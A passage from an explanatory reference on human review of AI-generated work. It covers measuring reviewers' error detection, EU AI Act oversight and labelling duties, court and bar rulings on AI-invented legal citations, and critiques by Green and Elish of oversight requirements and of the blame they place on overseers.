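The sample of routine reports is too small to prevent many errors, but it lets the company check its assumptions. Over a year the reviewers would read 120 reports, 12 of them faulty, and find about seven of the errors, so the error rate would look like 6%. To correct for this, the company can plant 20 known errors in copies of sampled reports. If the reviewers find 12, their detection rate is about 60%, which implies a real error rate of about 10%. With only 20 planted errors, the detection rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and the real error rate from 7.5% to 15%. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones.

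The company should change the plan as the models improve. Full checks of forecasts stop being worthwhile when the error rate falls below about 6%, and specialist sign-off stops being worthwhile below about 3%. The first check of a contract remains worthwhile until the error rate falls to about 0.4%. These thresholds depend on the harm from each error as well as the model, and that harm can change when somebody reuses a report. If a sales manager pastes an internal summary into an offer to a customer, a mistake that would have lost the company one hour could now lose it 300, so the summary needs the same checks as a contract before the offer goes out.

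## What laws, courts and professional bodies require of the checker

A company can decide how carefully to check its minutes and forecasts, but for some other work, a law, a court or a professional body decides who must check it and who is responsible for the errors that get through.

### What an overseer must be able to do under Article 14

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy with the amendments of July 2026, lists five things that overseers must be able to do. The table shows them next to results from the experiments described earlier.

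| The overseer must be able to | What people did in experiments |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | BCG consultants overrated GPT-4 on puzzles it couldn't solve, and overrated it more after using it |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias) | Virk and Liu's marketers saw a warning with every task and still found none of the flaws consistently |
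| Interpret its output correctly | Radiologists treated the AI's opinion and their own as independent |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Shaw and Nave's participants rejected 20% of the chatbot's wrong answers when they had no pay or feedback |
| Stop it safely | Not tested |

The second duty mentions automation bias by name, but it requires only that makers enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, and people who know about the tendency can still give in to it. More specific signals may work better, as cues about how far to trust each recommendation did for the doctors in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial. Makers could build such cues into their systems, since Article 14 provides for built-in measures.

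Companies that use a high-risk system also have a duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This fits the evidence better than a duty to be aware, because many reviewers in the experiments meant well but lacked knowledge or information. Companies may not take this duty very seriously, though. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it proves they have oversight.

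Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. Because the checks are separate, the second person can't simply copy the first, but both look at the same images, so they will probably make some of the same mistakes.

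### Which systems it covers, and from when

Article 14 covers AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as medical devices and lifts, and listed uses of AI in eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Drafting a report, writing code for a shop and forecasting furniture sales aren't on the list, so Article 14 doesn't apply to most of the work this reference describes.

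The high-risk category can cover some AI tools in a profession and not others. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies a tool that drafts judgments for judges as high-risk, but not one that helps lawyers prepare court documents. A clerk in an EU court who used AI to draft an order, as one did in Mississippi, would probably be making high-risk use of it, while the lawyers who filed invented citations would not.

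A company can also become subject to the rules by accident. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a law-firm article, warns that using a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk purpose can give a company the legal duties of the system's maker. The furniture company could take on these duties if it were in the EU and its managers used a chatbot to rank job applicants. Having a person review the ranking wouldn't change that. Under the Commission's draft, human involvement affects the classification only as evidence that the AI does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task.

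As of December 2026, none of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It says technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates apply whether or not the standards are finished, and advises companies not to count on another extension. It adds that systems already on the market at those dates will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, apart from special provisions for public authorities. Some high-risk systems could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years.

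### What already applies to ordinary writing

Two weaker duties in the AI Act apply to everyday office work. One requires companies that use AI to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. Until July 2026, companies had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the amended law, they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

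The other duty is to label AI-written text. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who professionally publishes such text to inform the public about matters of public interest has had to disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people who know the subject, so correcting the spelling doesn't count. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) gives a listed company's report to investors as an example of text that needs either a label or a review. Internal documents and a consultant's compliance advice to a client need neither.

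This legal definition of a real check is unusually clear, and it would rule out the director who reads a forecast in ten minutes without knowing how the manager made it. But the Commission gives academic peer review as an example of sufficient review, and peer reviewers at NeurIPS missed 100 invented references. A text can meet the standard and still contain errors that a search engine would expose. The exception also gives publishers a reason to call a quick read a review, because readers can't tell whether a text was reviewed carefully or skimmed. Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover discourage this, but an authority would first have to find out how the publisher checked the text.

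### What courts and professions ask of the person who signs

Lawyers' duties to courts and clients already cover work they do with AI. The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey and Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), which dealt with fictitious authorities in two unrelated cases. In one, a barrister had cited them, and in the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports, before using them. The judges compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work.

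Lawyers are responsible for false citations whether or not AI produced them. The judge who first dealt with the Haringey case could not establish whether AI had invented the five citations. According to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025), he still referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay costs.

The High Court decided not to start contempt proceedings against either lawyer. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the court also said heads of chambers and law-firm partners must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone understands these duties, and that courts will ask in future cases whether they did.

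The duty to confirm that a case exists takes only a database and a few minutes to fulfil. Comparing AI to a trainee is less convincing for other errors, because a lawyer who reads an AI draft as they would a trainee's will see fewer warning signs.

In the United States, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) explains how existing ethics rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and state authorities discipline lawyers. Its main rule, quoted in LawNext's *In first ethics ruling on gen AI* (2024), is that lawyers shouldn't rely on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review", which depends on the tool and the task.

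The opinion's example shows how hard that is to judge. It suggests that a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts needn't read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate. But if the lawyer checks 20 summaries, there is about a one in 20 chance of finding no mistakes even when the tool gets 14% of summaries wrong, and that tool would produce around 70 faulty summaries in a batch of 500. The opinion also allows less checking when a lawyer's experience with a tool gives good reason to rely on it. That is sensible in principle, but people tend to check less after a run of good results, whether or not the results justify it.

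Texas has a stricter rule for medicine. Under Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, health practitioners may use AI to help with diagnosis only if they review all the records it creates, to the standards of the state's medical board. They must also tell their patients that they use AI. The required review can still miss errors. A doctor who has just seen the patient is well placed to notice a wrong statement in the notes, but less well placed to notice a symptom that the AI left out.

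All these rules leave full responsibility with the professional who signs. Ezel's *What do the ethics rules require of a lawyer*, a summary of Opinion 512, states that the lawyer "remains fully responsible for the work". The AI Act, by contrast, places the duties in Articles 14 and 26 on the companies that make and use the system rather than on the overseer personally. This doesn't necessarily protect the overseer, because according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, how closely that person followed the maker's instructions will matter if the system causes harm and someone questions the company's compliance.

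### Green's case against requiring oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on how public bodies should use algorithms. Such policies allow algorithms into serious decisions on condition that a person oversees them, but research shows that people often can't do what the policies expect. They accept bad advice, and when they override the algorithm they often make the decision worse. Green argues that oversight therefore leaves the algorithm's faults in place while reassuring officials and the public that somebody is dealing with them. Agencies can then adopt systems they would otherwise have to fix or reject, and when such a system harms someone, the agency and the seller can blame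 the person who had the final say.

The experiments mostly support Green's claim that people are poor overseers, though some arrangements, such as requiring written reasons, made them better. The claim holds best for the least demanding arrangement, in which a person looks at the AI's answer and approves it.

His claim that oversight makes faulty systems acceptable is harder to test, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without the requirement, but a 2016 case illustrates how it could happen. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that uses a secret formula to estimate the risk of reoffending, partly because judges remained free to disagree with the score. If judges seldom do so, that freedom offers defendants little protection. The Commission's draft guidelines rule out a similar argument, since under them a system does not count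 as low-risk just because a person is involved. The labelling rule still allows that kind of argument, because a review removes the label even if it finds nothing.

Green wrote about governments, and the argument is weaker for ordinary office work. The furniture company didn't need anyone's permission to forecast its sales with an LLM, and it would probably have done so without a reviewer. Oversight could still reassure the director who receives the forecast.

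### The person who takes the blame

The overseer in Green's last step is what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a failure of a complex system over which they had little control, and so protects the system and the company behind it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver.

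One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the light on their control panel showed only that it had received the signal to close, so they couldn't see the reactor's actual state. An employee who watches an AI agent's log is in a similar position if the orders in the log look reasonable but the forecast behind them is wrong.

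Elish's idea is a poor fit for some of the people in the court cases. The Delaware lawyer who signed an unread brief had complete control, because he could have looked up every quotation. The very junior barrister in the Haringey case could also have looked up her citations, although the High Court's message to heads of chambers suggests that it didn't think the fault was hers alone. The more a checker can find out for themselves, the fairer it is to blame them for a missed error.

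### What liability can and can't improve

The main reply to Green and Elish is that responsibility changes behaviour. In Huang and colleagues' model of delegation, a worker hands a task to a less reliable AI because success matters less to the worker than to the institution. If liability raised the worker's stake to 26 points, the same as the institution's, delegating would save one point of effort but lose 1.3 points on average, so the worker would go back to doing the task by hand.

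Liability works in this example because the worker can do the task well and only needs a reason to. It helps less when people can't see the error. Even with pay and feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers, and bonuses had no consistent effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment. The threat of sanctions is therefore a good way to get lawyers to look up their citations, but it won't do much to help them notice a missing argument.

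Firms, unlike individual reviewers, can improve a reviewer's ability to find errors by providing the original data, more time or a second specialist. Liability should therefore improve checks most when it falls on firms. Court practice is mixed. The Delaware judge fined the lawyer but not his firm, which had a policy and a training programme. If those are enough to protect a firm, liability will mainly encourage firms to write policies. The High Court's demand for measures that are effective in practice gives partners a stronger reason to find out whether their reviewers catch errors.

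The other reply is that people harmed by a mistake need somebody to hold to account. A client can sue a lawyer or complain to a regulator, which can strike off the lawyer but not a chatbot. This responsibility is valuable even when it prevents no errors, but it doesn't have to rest on one person. Australia's government recovered part of the fee it had paid Deloitte without needing to establish which employee had let the invented references through.

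Green also wants to preserve accountability. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he wants it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public should then be able to review and approve that case. Article 14 comes close to requiring such evidence because it says people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", but it doesn't define the word or set a detection rate. A system's maker could give the word a meaning by planting errors in the output and publishing how many the intended overseers caught.
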